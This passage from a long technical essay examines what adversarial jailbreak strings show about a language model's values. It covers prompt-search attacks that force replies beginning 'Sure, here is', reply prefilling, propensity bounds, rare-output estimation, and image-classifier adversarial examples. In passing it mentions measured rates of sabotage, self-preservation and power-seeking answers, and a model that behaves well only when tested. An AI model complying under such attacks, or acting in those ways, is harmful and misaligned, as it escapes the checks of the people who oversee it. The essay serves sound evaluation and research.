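Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied the same question with larger models and the vocabulary of control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system by its inputs. They took snippets of Wikipedia text and searched for a prefix of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. How often they succeeded depended on the target:

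- The token that really came next in the article was reachable at least 97% of the time in all three models.
- The 75 tokens that the model itself ranked as most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time.
- Tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, down to the least likely, were reachable only 46% of the time in Falcon-7b, a model with seven billion weights.

Some of the least likely tokens needed a prefix of only four tokens or fewer. These percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prefix exists. But Bhargava and colleagues also proved that a prefix of a given length can't produce some outputs of a single attention layer, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. This happens when the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the target for the prefix to correct, though the limit loosens as the prefix grows.

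So a short string can usually make a model say something that was already a fairly likely continuation, but it can't make a model say just anything. "Sure, here is" is a common way for a helpful assistant to begin, so 0.97 is plausible for the opening of the reply in the running case, but it is too high for an arbitrary sentence. Both sets of experiments used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, and Bhargava and colleagues only tried to control one output token at a time.

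### Wolf's theorem

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) contains the theorem that a commenter on the February 2026 post cited and then withdrew. The theorem does not show that the right prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain.

It gives every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treats the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

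P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The theorem then makes three assumptions:

- The ill-behaved part has some weight, however small: α > 0.
- The two parts are distinguishable. In text sampled from P₋, each further sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.
- The average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number, under every possible prompt.

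If all three hold, then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The prompt in the proof consists of sentences sampled from P₋. Each sentence is evidence that the text comes from P₋, so the weight of P₋ in the mixture grows until the whole model behaves much like P₋.

The model therefore becomes about as bad as its ill-behaved part, and no worse. Suppose γ is −0.2 and ε is 0.05. The theorem then guarantees that some prompt brings the average score below −0.15. A model would meet that bound if 42% of its sentences were perfectly good and 58% were terrible. The theorem guarantees near-certain misbehaviour only when γ is close to −1, which requires a part of the model that behaves terribly whatever the prompt. A model that gives out a weapon recipe once in a million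 requests need not contain such a part.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained to be a well-behaved assistant. They could not extract a real P₋, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the original. After about three sentences the original began to turn disagreeable, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. This is closer to the persona explanation of jailbreaks than to the running case, because the prompts were readable text in a bad character's voice.

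The formula also shows why a successful search is such weak evidence of how well behaved a model was before the search. The prompt length that guarantees bad behaviour depends on the logarithm of 1/α. If developers made the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer, that length would grow by only 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated values of β from 5 to 20, which puts the increase between a third of a sentence and one and a half. An attacker would hardly notice the difference, though ordinary users would see the bad behaviour far less often.

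### Counting in bits

An evaluator can roughly compare how much choice the attacker had in picking a string with how much the model's behaviour had to change. Both can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the possibilities, so choosing one item out of N takes log₂ N bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, each token carries about 15 bits and a string of twenty carries about 300.

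Suppose the model complies with the plain request once in a million times. Raising that to near certainty multiplies the probability by about a million, which is about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). The attacker could have got the same result without the string by asking a million times and keeping the one reply that complied. The string can therefore encode about fifteen times as many bits as the change requires.

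Attackers cannot turn all 300 bits into control over the output. Fort's token experiments suggest that it takes about 8 bits of input to fix one bit of output, and at that rate 300 bits of input would fix about 36 bits of output. That is still more than 20, but the rate was measured on one tiny model and is only a rough guide.

This shows that the search could have produced the whole change. Whether it did is a separate question, because capacity is not the same as selection used. The 300 bits count all the strings that the attacker could have chosen. The selection used depends on how rare the successful ones are:

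selection used = −log₂ (share of comparable strings that work at least as well)

If half of all random twenty-token strings got the model to comply, the evaluator's string would represent only one bit of selection, despite its length. A user who pasted in garbled text might get past the refusal by accident, which would be a serious finding about the model. If only one string in a billion worked, the search would have supplied about 30 bits, and the success would be much more informative about the search.

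An evaluator can estimate what share of strings produce the behaviour by adding random ones to the same request. If none of ten thousand works, the true share is probably below three in ten thousand, which means the search supplied at least about 12 bits. The number of strings the search tried is a poor guide to this share, because a search that follows the gradient towards promising changes can reach a one-in-a-trillion string after trying far fewer than a trillion.

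### The attacker's words and the model's

The count applies to the opening of the reply, since that is all the attacker's score rewarded. The probability of the whole reply splits in two:

p(reply | request, string) = p(opening | request, string) × p(rest | request, string, opening)

The search increased only the first factor. The string also could not have encoded the rest, because three hundred bits can specify only about twenty arbitrary tokens, and a set of instructions takes several hundred tokens.

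If the developer allows the evaluator to write the start of the model's reply, as some do, the evaluator can remove the string, begin the reply with "Sure, here is", and let the model continue. If it still gives the instructions, the string was only needed to produce the first few words. If the model firmly valued not helping, we would expect it to stop after a sentence or so, so its continuing is better evidence about its values than the opening is. This evidence isn't decisive, because the models that Carlini and colleagues studied readily carried on once they had begun.

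An attacker who controls a model's activations can dictate more than a hundred output tokens per position controlled, so the attacker may have specified every word of a short harmful paragraph. An evaluator should check how long the target text was before attributing any of the paragraph to the model.

### Harmless targets as a control

The most direct way to estimate how often a search would succeed against a sound model is to aim the same search at harmless replies. The evaluator picks replies that are as improbable as compliance with the weapon request, such as answering a question about train times with a remark about tulips, and runs the search for each one with the same budget.

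If the search can elicit text about tulips as easily as weapon instructions, the search explains the result, and the evaluator need not suppose that the model leaned towards harm. If the weapon instructions are much easier to elicit, something in the model favoured them, and the evaluator has a reason to look for it. If they are harder to elicit, that would suggest that refusal training still has some effect when the adversarial string is present.

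A high success rate on harmful requests is hard to interpret without a control that compares harmful targets with harmless ones of equal probability. Fort's random target sequences and Bhargava and colleagues' evenly sampled tokens come close to such a control, but neither study made that comparison.

The targets need to be matched carefully, because two equally improbable targets may not be equally difficult to reach. Among the tokens that Bhargava and colleagues managed to reach, a token's initial rank hardly predicted how long a prefix was needed to produce it. An evaluator should use many control targets and make them fluent, since a search may produce ordinary sentences more easily than incoherent text. The evaluator could also train a copy of the model to refuse a harmless topic, such as cake recipes, by the same method that taught it to refuse weapon requests. If the search breaks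 both refusals equally often, the weakness lies in how refusals work and isn't specific to harmful requests.

### Searching only realistic prompts

The short search in the table had a high likelihood ratio because a sound model rarely misbehaves on prompts that people really write. Restricting the search in this way is the idea behind investigator agents, language models that other researchers train to find prompts which bring out a given behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, treat the task as inference. Given that the behaviour occurred, which prompt probably led to it? By Bayes' rule,

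p(prompt | behaviour) ∝ p(prompt) × p(behaviour | prompt)

An ordinary attack maximises only the last term. The extra term, p(prompt), penalises prompts that people are unlikely to type. In the running case, twenty random-looking tokens lower that term by close to 300 bits and raise the other by at most 20. The string is therefore a far less likely explanation of how a model came to give weapon instructions to a member of the public than a plain request combined with one-in-a-million bad luck.

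Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used such agents in 2025 to measure a model's tendencies. Its summary of the work, on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, describes a "propensity bound", which is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language. Transluce used reinforcement learning to train the agents to write realistic prompts, and tested open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen.

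A standard inequality shows how a search can yield a lower bound at all. Let p be the distribution of ordinary prompts, q the distribution of prompts that the agent writes, and s(x) the probability that prompt x produces the behaviour. Then

log₂ (overall rate under p) ≥ average over q of log₂ s(x) − D(q‖p)

where D(q‖p) is the number of bits by which the agent's prompts are, on average, more typical of the agent than of ordinary users. Suppose that each of the agent's prompts works half the time, which costs one bit, and that D is 10 bits. The behaviour must then occur in at least one ordinary prompt in 2,048. The same formula applied to a single nonsense string gives a bound of about one in 2³⁰⁰, which is true and useless.

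A low bound doesn't rule out a problem with the model, because the agent may have searched badly. The answer also depends on whose prompts count as ordinary. A prompt can look realistic but describe a situation that almost never arises, which matters for hidden triggers.

Whether or not a search is realistic, an evaluator also inflates the rate of misbehaviour by picking the prompts on which a model misbehaved and then reporting the rate on those same prompts. Statisticians call this circular analysis. *Propensity Inference*, written by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, takes explicit measures against it when estimating how 12 features of a model's situation affect its tendency towards unsanctioned behaviour. The simplest precaution is to choose prompts using one set of samples and measure the rate on another.

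Reporting a rate is better than reporting a single success. Anthropic's tool Bloom generates scenarios for a chosen behaviour and measures the share of runs in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. Anthropic has published Bloom results for 16 models on behaviours that include sabotage and self-preservation. Because the scenarios are generated, these rates are better for comparing models than for predicting what users will see.

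### Estimating rare outputs directly

The forum post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* distinguishes a method that amplifies unwanted behaviours so that they surface from a related one that estimates their exact probability. An attack finds a rare behaviour but does not measure how rare it is, which an evaluator usually needs to know to judge the model.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, showed that a search can do both if it keeps a record of how much it tilted the odds. The technique is importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the ordinary distribution p, the researcher draws them from a tilted distribution q that favours the rare output, and then gives each success a smaller weight:

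probability of the output under p = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if x produces the output, otherwise 0]

Importance sampling counts a success as a billionth of a success if the search made that input a billion times more common than it would ordinarily be. Wu and Hilton adapted one of the leading methods for finding nonsense strings to use this weighting. They tested it on very small language models, with one to four layers, and on output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They checked the estimates by running each model on more than four billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best of the methods they compared.

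Search-based estimates are zero when the search finds nothing, even if the behaviour is possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from output to input. No search will find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried estimating probabilities by extrapolating from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for an input that produces the output. This did worse than importance sampling but better than plain random sampling.

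Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirmed that input search often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. They proposed a method that approaches the rare event in stages within the space of activations. Nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each, for example, give a probability of one in a billion. Their method was generally more accurate than the older extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. When underestimates were much worse, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a safety auditor may reasonably prefer it. Parulekar and Liu worked with very small models and single-token outputs, so we shouldn't yet expect these methods to give a reliable figure for a full set of weapon instructions.

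*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that evaluators can use on a large model. The evaluator measures each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled reply shows the behaviour, and converts each probability p to the score −log(−log p). The evaluator then fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line predicts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

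Jones and colleagues' tests on versions of Anthropic's Claude included requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often different developers' instructions would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and those errors were also small.

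If a million people each send a request that has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets one. A behaviour that takes a nonsense string to bring out reliably may therefore still reach ordinary users. Jones and colleagues also warn that optimising over prompts can turn up behaviours too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. Their forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, an assumption that fails when attackers adapt to the model.

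Wu and Hilton consider a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested. They suggest estimating the probability that it acts catastrophically over inputs varied enough to include anything it might encounter in use. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined very strictly, so that the model could not meet the definition by accident. Even a sound model will sometimes produce a few terrible sentences across that many inputs.

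## Testing whether the input carries learned features: the evidence from image classifiers

A search can only exploit something already in the model. The twenty tokens in the running case might exploit a quirk of this model's weights that would not reappear if the model were retrained from scratch, or they might exploit a pattern the model learned because it helped predict the training data. A quirk will probably cause failures only when somebody searches for it, but a learned pattern can also occur in ordinary text and cause the same failure there.

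Researchers have studied this question most closely in image classifiers, which need so little compute that they can be retrained many times. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples can come from patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. The title overstates this claim, as they later made clear. For years before that, the common view was that adversarial examples were aberrations arising from the vast number of possible images or from chance patterns in the training set. The 2019 experiments are still the natural starting point for testing whether a meaningless-looking input can carry something that a model learned.

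### Useful features and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Suppose there are two classes, cats (y = +1) and dogs (y = −1). A feature is ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over the data. A useful feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if it still does this after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change δ to every image:

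E[inf over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach. The non-robust features relevant to this debate are useful on ordinary images but not robustly useful.

A feature can predict the class very well and still be fragile. For example, two measurements of an image might each follow a bell curve within each class. The coarse measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fine one averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either measurement alone classifies about 98% of the animals correctly, and both have a usefulness of 0.89 after scaling.

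Now let an attacker shift each measurement by up to 0.2. For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a simple formula:

robust usefulness = usefulness − (size of allowed change × sensitivity)

The coarse measurement drops from 0.89 to 0.72 and still points to the right class. The fine one drops to −0.89, so it now points to the wrong class as reliably as it used to point to the right one.

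Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for getting the labels right, so the classifier will use both measurements. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. Adversarial training, by contrast, penalises the classifier for relying on the fine measurement. At each step, the developer finds the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered image.

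### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features make classifiers vulnerable, then removing those features from the training images should produce a sturdier classifier without any special training. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and ships:

1. They trained one network adversarially, so that it relied mainly on robust features.
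2. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the original.
3. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Only features that the robust network used should now predict the label.
4. They trained a fresh network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, then tested it on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without an attack.

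The control experiment used the same procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The attacks had a size of 0.25 or 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes to the pixel values. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about two steps out of 255.

| How the network was trained | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
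|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The networks in the last two rows differ only in the images they were trained on, yet one withstood nearly half of the smaller attacks and the other almost none. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data and is not simply a defect of ordinary training.

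Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a stronger attack that could change every colour value by up to eight steps. An adversarially trained network still classified 61.6% of the images correctly, but a network trained on filtered images classified only 2.0% correctly. Crawford and colleagues found that the filter had left non-robust features in the images, which explains much of the gap.

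### Training on the wrong labels

The better-known experiment tried to teach a network with non-robust features alone:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they chose a target class and added a tiny perturbation that made the network report that class. In one version they chose the target at random. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so that cats became deer and dogs became frogs.
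3. They relabelled each image with its target class. To a person, the new training set contained plain pictures of cats with the label "deer".
4. They trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on clean photographs with the correct labels.

The fresh network classified 63.3% of the clean photographs correctly after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on shifted ones. Guessing would give 10%. On larger photographs from a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

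The fresh network gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of clean photographs, far less often than it gave the correct one. These results surprised people because almost everything visible in the shifted training set links cats to the label "deer", so we would expect a network trained on it to call a clean photograph of a cat a deer.

The correct answers cannot have come from anything a person would notice in the training images, so they must have come from the perturbations. Whatever the search added to a picture of a cat to make the original network classify it as a deer must also be present in real photographs of deer. If the search had only found quirks of the original network, the fresh network would have learned those quirks and nothing that helped it classify real deer.

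A control experiment supports this explanation. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features, the fresh network classified only 5.8% of clean photographs correctly. It gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, which is what we would expect from the visible content of its training images.

The experiment also helps explain why adversarial examples often transfer, so that an image optimised against one network fools others too. Networks trained independently on similar data probably learn many of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted images, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* says that, on this theory, training is "too smart",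 not "too dumb", because it finds every pattern that works, including the ones nobody meant it to use.

### What the critics found

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper from several researchers, with the authors' replies. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, even commenters who were sceptical at first replicated and extended the findings. Still, the comments narrowed the conclusions anyone can draw from the findings.

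In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh tested whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of features that people use. Random relabelling removes any connection between an obvious feature, such as the shape of a cat, and the new labels. A perturbation that makes an image very slightly more cat-like then creates a weak connection that a network can learn from. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean photographs, so leakage accounts for a real share of the random-target result. With the shifted labels it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The shifted-label experiment is therefore more reliable evidence, although its headline accuracy is lower.

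Goh also found a weakness in the definition of a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues had in mind features that are useful and fragile because they combine many faint, fragile signals. But a mixture of one robust, useful feature and one fragile, useless feature also meets the definition, even though the fragile part doesn't help prediction. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the definition allows such mixtures, but argued that the shifted-label experiment rules them out as an explanation. If the features were such mixtures, the perturbation would flip only the useless part, and the fresh network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class.

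*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and used it to label the training set. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images that the first had labelled wrongly, with those wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test images. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

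Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the perturbation experiment is a special case of this. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the leaked information is the original network's features, as they had argued from the start. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field as a frog, and a new network can learn the association from that wrong label.

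Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks treated the result as part of the wider problem of distribution shift, in which a model meets data that differ from its training data. Models often rely on superficial statistics, and adversarial examples are the worst case of those statistics changing. In one experiment they cited, everything but the finest detail was removed from ImageNet photographs, leaving images that look plain grey to a person. Networks still classified half of them correctly, out of a thousand possible classes. Adversarial training mostly shifts this reliance to other superficial patterns. In their example, it cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations therefore hasn't necessarily learned the concept that people have.

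### Failures that are only bugs

The most direct challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran modified the standard search to look for a perturbation that would fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the right answer. The resulting images fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images from the standard search.

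Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images, and a fresh network learned almost nothing about the true classes. With one common way of limiting the perturbation, it classified 2.8% of clean photographs correctly and gave the shifted label for 70.8%. The perturbations reflected only quirks of the target network. Nakkiran concluded that the standard search finds features, "but bugs are abundant as well".

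Bugs can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on a tenth of the examples. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. But a large network trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01, on a scale where black and white differ by 2. When Nakkiran stopped the training early, the network was robust.

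Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They said they had argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile features would remain, and had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. An evaluator therefore has to ask whether each particular failure comes from a bug or a learned feature, and the answer depends partly on how the attacker searched.

Crawford and colleagues measure this by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and comparing the copies' average output on the original and adversarial images. They divide the difference by the typical difference between genuine images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other copies also treat the altered cat as something like a deer, so the perturbation has probably changed learned features, while a score near 0 means the attack exploited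 a weakness specific to the attacked network.

On CIFAR-10, very small perturbations produced a sizeable share of bugs, while larger ones worked mostly through features. Bugs also survived ordinary changes to the image less often than features did. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts, 95% of standard adversarial images kept the attacker's label. Only 4% of the images built not to transfer kept it, and 86% went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues think real cases lie on a spectrum between bugs and features. Their score assumes that retrained copies draw similar boundaries between classes, which may not hold for every design or dataset.

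An evaluator can apply both checks to the running case by trying the string on separately trained models and by making small edits to it. If the string works on those models and still works after the edits, it more likely carries something learned. The checks are weaker for text than for images. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so a string that stops working after an edit might still have carried a learned pattern. Separately trained models may also share a fault because they trained on similar data.

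### Are the features real?

Later work has disputed how much these features reflect the world. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the 2023 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* argues that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and are not useful to networks that learn in other ways. If so, the features predict labels without being a general-purpose description of what is in the picture. Results from supervised classifiers may therefore not carry over to chat models, which learn first by predicting text and only later from human ratings.

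Two papers from 2026 suggest that the features still have practical consequences. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extends the finding to medical images, where the patterns look like noise when researchers isolate them. *Natural Jammers* reports that non-robust features can mislead a classifier even on unaltered photographs. It identifies a set of ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones. Such failures can therefore happen without an attacker, and an adversarial example can be an early warning of mistakes that ordinary users will encounter.

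### Interference between features

A newer explanation starts from how networks store features. A network represents each feature as a direction in its activations. If the activations at some layer are a list of 500 numbers, only 500 directions can be at right angles to one another, but the network can pack in many more if it lets them overlap slightly. This packing is called superposition, and its cost is interference. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

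reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between the two directions. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many. Suppose that 200 unrelated features each overlap with "deer" by 0.05. Activating each of them by only 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for "deer", which might be as much as a real deer would.

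*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that very small networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that the packing itself might not cause the vulnerability, since a network with more features also gives an attacker more to exploit.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions, using small networks with only 20 units to represent 100 features. When they made the features rarer in the data, superposition rose, and vulnerability mostly rose too. When they trained the networks adversarially on equally sparse data, both fell. This partly answers Casper's objection, because the second test did not change the data.

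Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with sparse autoencoders, tools meant to separate a network's activity into individual features. Adversarially trained versions were easier to separate, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work by adding up interference. But nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a network this size, so the researchers could not show that superposition causes the vulnerability there.

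Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features to predict attacks. In small artificial networks, the perturbations found by a standard search closely matched the predicted directions, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1. When a network had enough room to store every class separately, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and boosted "ship", in line with the overlaps between those classes. The match was much weaker when the layer was wider.

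This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlation between inputs in their artificial data. With uncorrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Transfer is therefore evidence that an attack exploits something the training data shaped, but it doesn't show that the perturbation contains a pattern that predicts the right answer.

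Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that all vulnerability requires it. The theory is also compatible with the shifted-label result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in themselves, so a network trained on them learns something useful. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) brings the two accounts closer together by proposing that adversarial training discards non-robust features both because an attacker can flip them and because they interfere heavily with other features.

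Superposition adds a third possibility besides bugs and features. An attack may activate features that the model learned for good reasons, but in a combination that no natural input produces. The failure would then be an accident, even though every feature involved was learned. If the nonsense string works this way, finding familiar features active inside the model would not show that ordinary text could cause the same reply. The evaluator would have to check whether ordinary text ever activates those features together.

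### People can be fooled as well

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo that makes it less convincing that only an alien mind would change its answer because of a barely visible pattern. They trained image classifiers adversarially, which makes them harder to fool, and then searched for perturbed images that would still fool them. The perturbations had a size of up to 30, while two typical photographs in the collection differ by about 130. People who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their judgements, often seeing the animal that the search had aimed for. Random perturbations of the same size had no effect on them.

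The experiment shows that a search can find small, precisely aimed changes that alter what a person sees. It doesn't show that people use the same hidden patterns as a standard network, because these perturbations were much larger than the ones that fool ordinary classifiers. We wouldn't conclude from the viewers' mistakes that they secretly wanted to misidentify the animal, and we should be just as careful about inferring a network's values when a search changes its answer.

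### From features to values

Casper reviewed seven lines of evidence and answered that adversarial examples are "definitively" features. The review is more cautious than that answer, since Casper judged three of the seven lines inconclusive and concluded that the truth is somewhere between bugs and features, but mostly on the side of features. Casper gave the most weight to the shifted-label experiment. One commenter on the review thought superposition made bugs a more plausible explanation than Casper allowed, and work from 2025 has strengthened that objection.

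Casper drew a lesson about interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. If networks rely on useful patterns that people cannot perceive, explanations in intuitive human terms may always miss part of what networks do. This claim concerns the features that networks respond to, not their goals.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* extends the argument to alignment. A function that judges whether an action looks good may be right on nearly every natural input, but it becomes dangerous when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it, because the search may find the unnatural inputs where the function is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether developers could fix this. Yudkowsky expected that learned functions would always contain odd regions that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power would not remove them.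 Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough model and enough data.

The essay tentatively agrees with Christiano, largely because Gaziv's networks came so close to human judgements. One reply argued that adversarial training only treats symptoms. The training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and a reliable source of correct labels, and neither exists for a superintelligent system that can rearrange the world. The worry applies even if the function being searched has no goals, because the pressure comes from the system doing the searching.

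An evaluator who discovers that a classifier uses a hidden pattern can infer that it has learned something other than what its developers intended. The developers wanted it to recognise deer, and it does so partly by a texture that an attacker can add to a photograph of a cat. The mismatch is between what the developers rewarded and what they intended. It isn't inner misalignment, because the training rewarded correct labels on photographs and the texture helps to produce them.

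"Deer" is the right answer for the altered cat by the criterion the classifier has learned, so it would be a mistake to say that the classifier wants the wrong answer. It also does nothing to bring about more mistakes or more deer. Its features determine what a system counts as a deer, but something else has to determine how the system responds to one. A farmer could connect the same classifier to a gate that lets deer in or to an alarm that scares them off. The two devices would share every feature, robust and non-robust, but have opposite effects on deer.

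A chat model is a harder case because its outputs are acts that a learned criterion can guide. Suppose the model in the running case refuses requests that match its learned criterion for "harmful", and the string carries features that count against a match. The model then resembles a guard who is supposed to admit only staff but has learned to recognise them by their lanyards, and so admits a thief who wears one. The guard has a bad criterion, which supports the narrow-rule explanation of the jailbreak but gives no reason to think he is on the thief's side.

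The lanyard alone doesn't show that the guard cares about theft, either, because a conscientious guard and an indifferent one might both wave the thief through. If they recognised the thief despite the lanyard, only the indifferent guard would still open the door. For the model, the corresponding evidence would have to come from its internal activity.

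## Finding what a nonsense string changes inside a language model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can now partly measure whether it still represents a request as harmful when the evaluator adds the string. It helps to ask first whether the string has meaning for the model, because a string the model can interpret is closer to a readable trick than to a fault.

### Gibberish that models can read

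In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for text that makes sense to models but not to people. They took ordinary sentences and searched for garbled versions that two small chat models would translate back into the originals. A sentence about a girl called Carly who collected starfish became a jumble of code fragments, punctuation and pieces of other words, with "starfish", "seastar" and the numbers from the original sentence scattered through it.

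They then gave models the garbled text and asked about it in plain English. Some of the texts described things that don't exist, so models couldn't answer from memory, and others were easy arithmetic problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that weren't used in the search, including GPT-4o.

| Text the model received | Questions about invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
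| Original sentences | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Words shuffled, with symbols inserted | 54% | 27% |

The search started from shuffled words like those in the last row and made them much more useful to models, including models from other developers. The improvement was therefore not just a quirk of the two models the search ran on.

Duan and colleagues also trained three models on 1,000 good answers, each paired with a garbled version of its instruction. A judge model rated these models above ones trained on the readable instructions between 47% and 52% of the time. On benchmark questions, the largest model scored 74.8% after training with garbled instructions, 76.0% with readable ones and 62.7% with random tokens. The gap between garbled instructions and random tokens was narrower for the smaller models.

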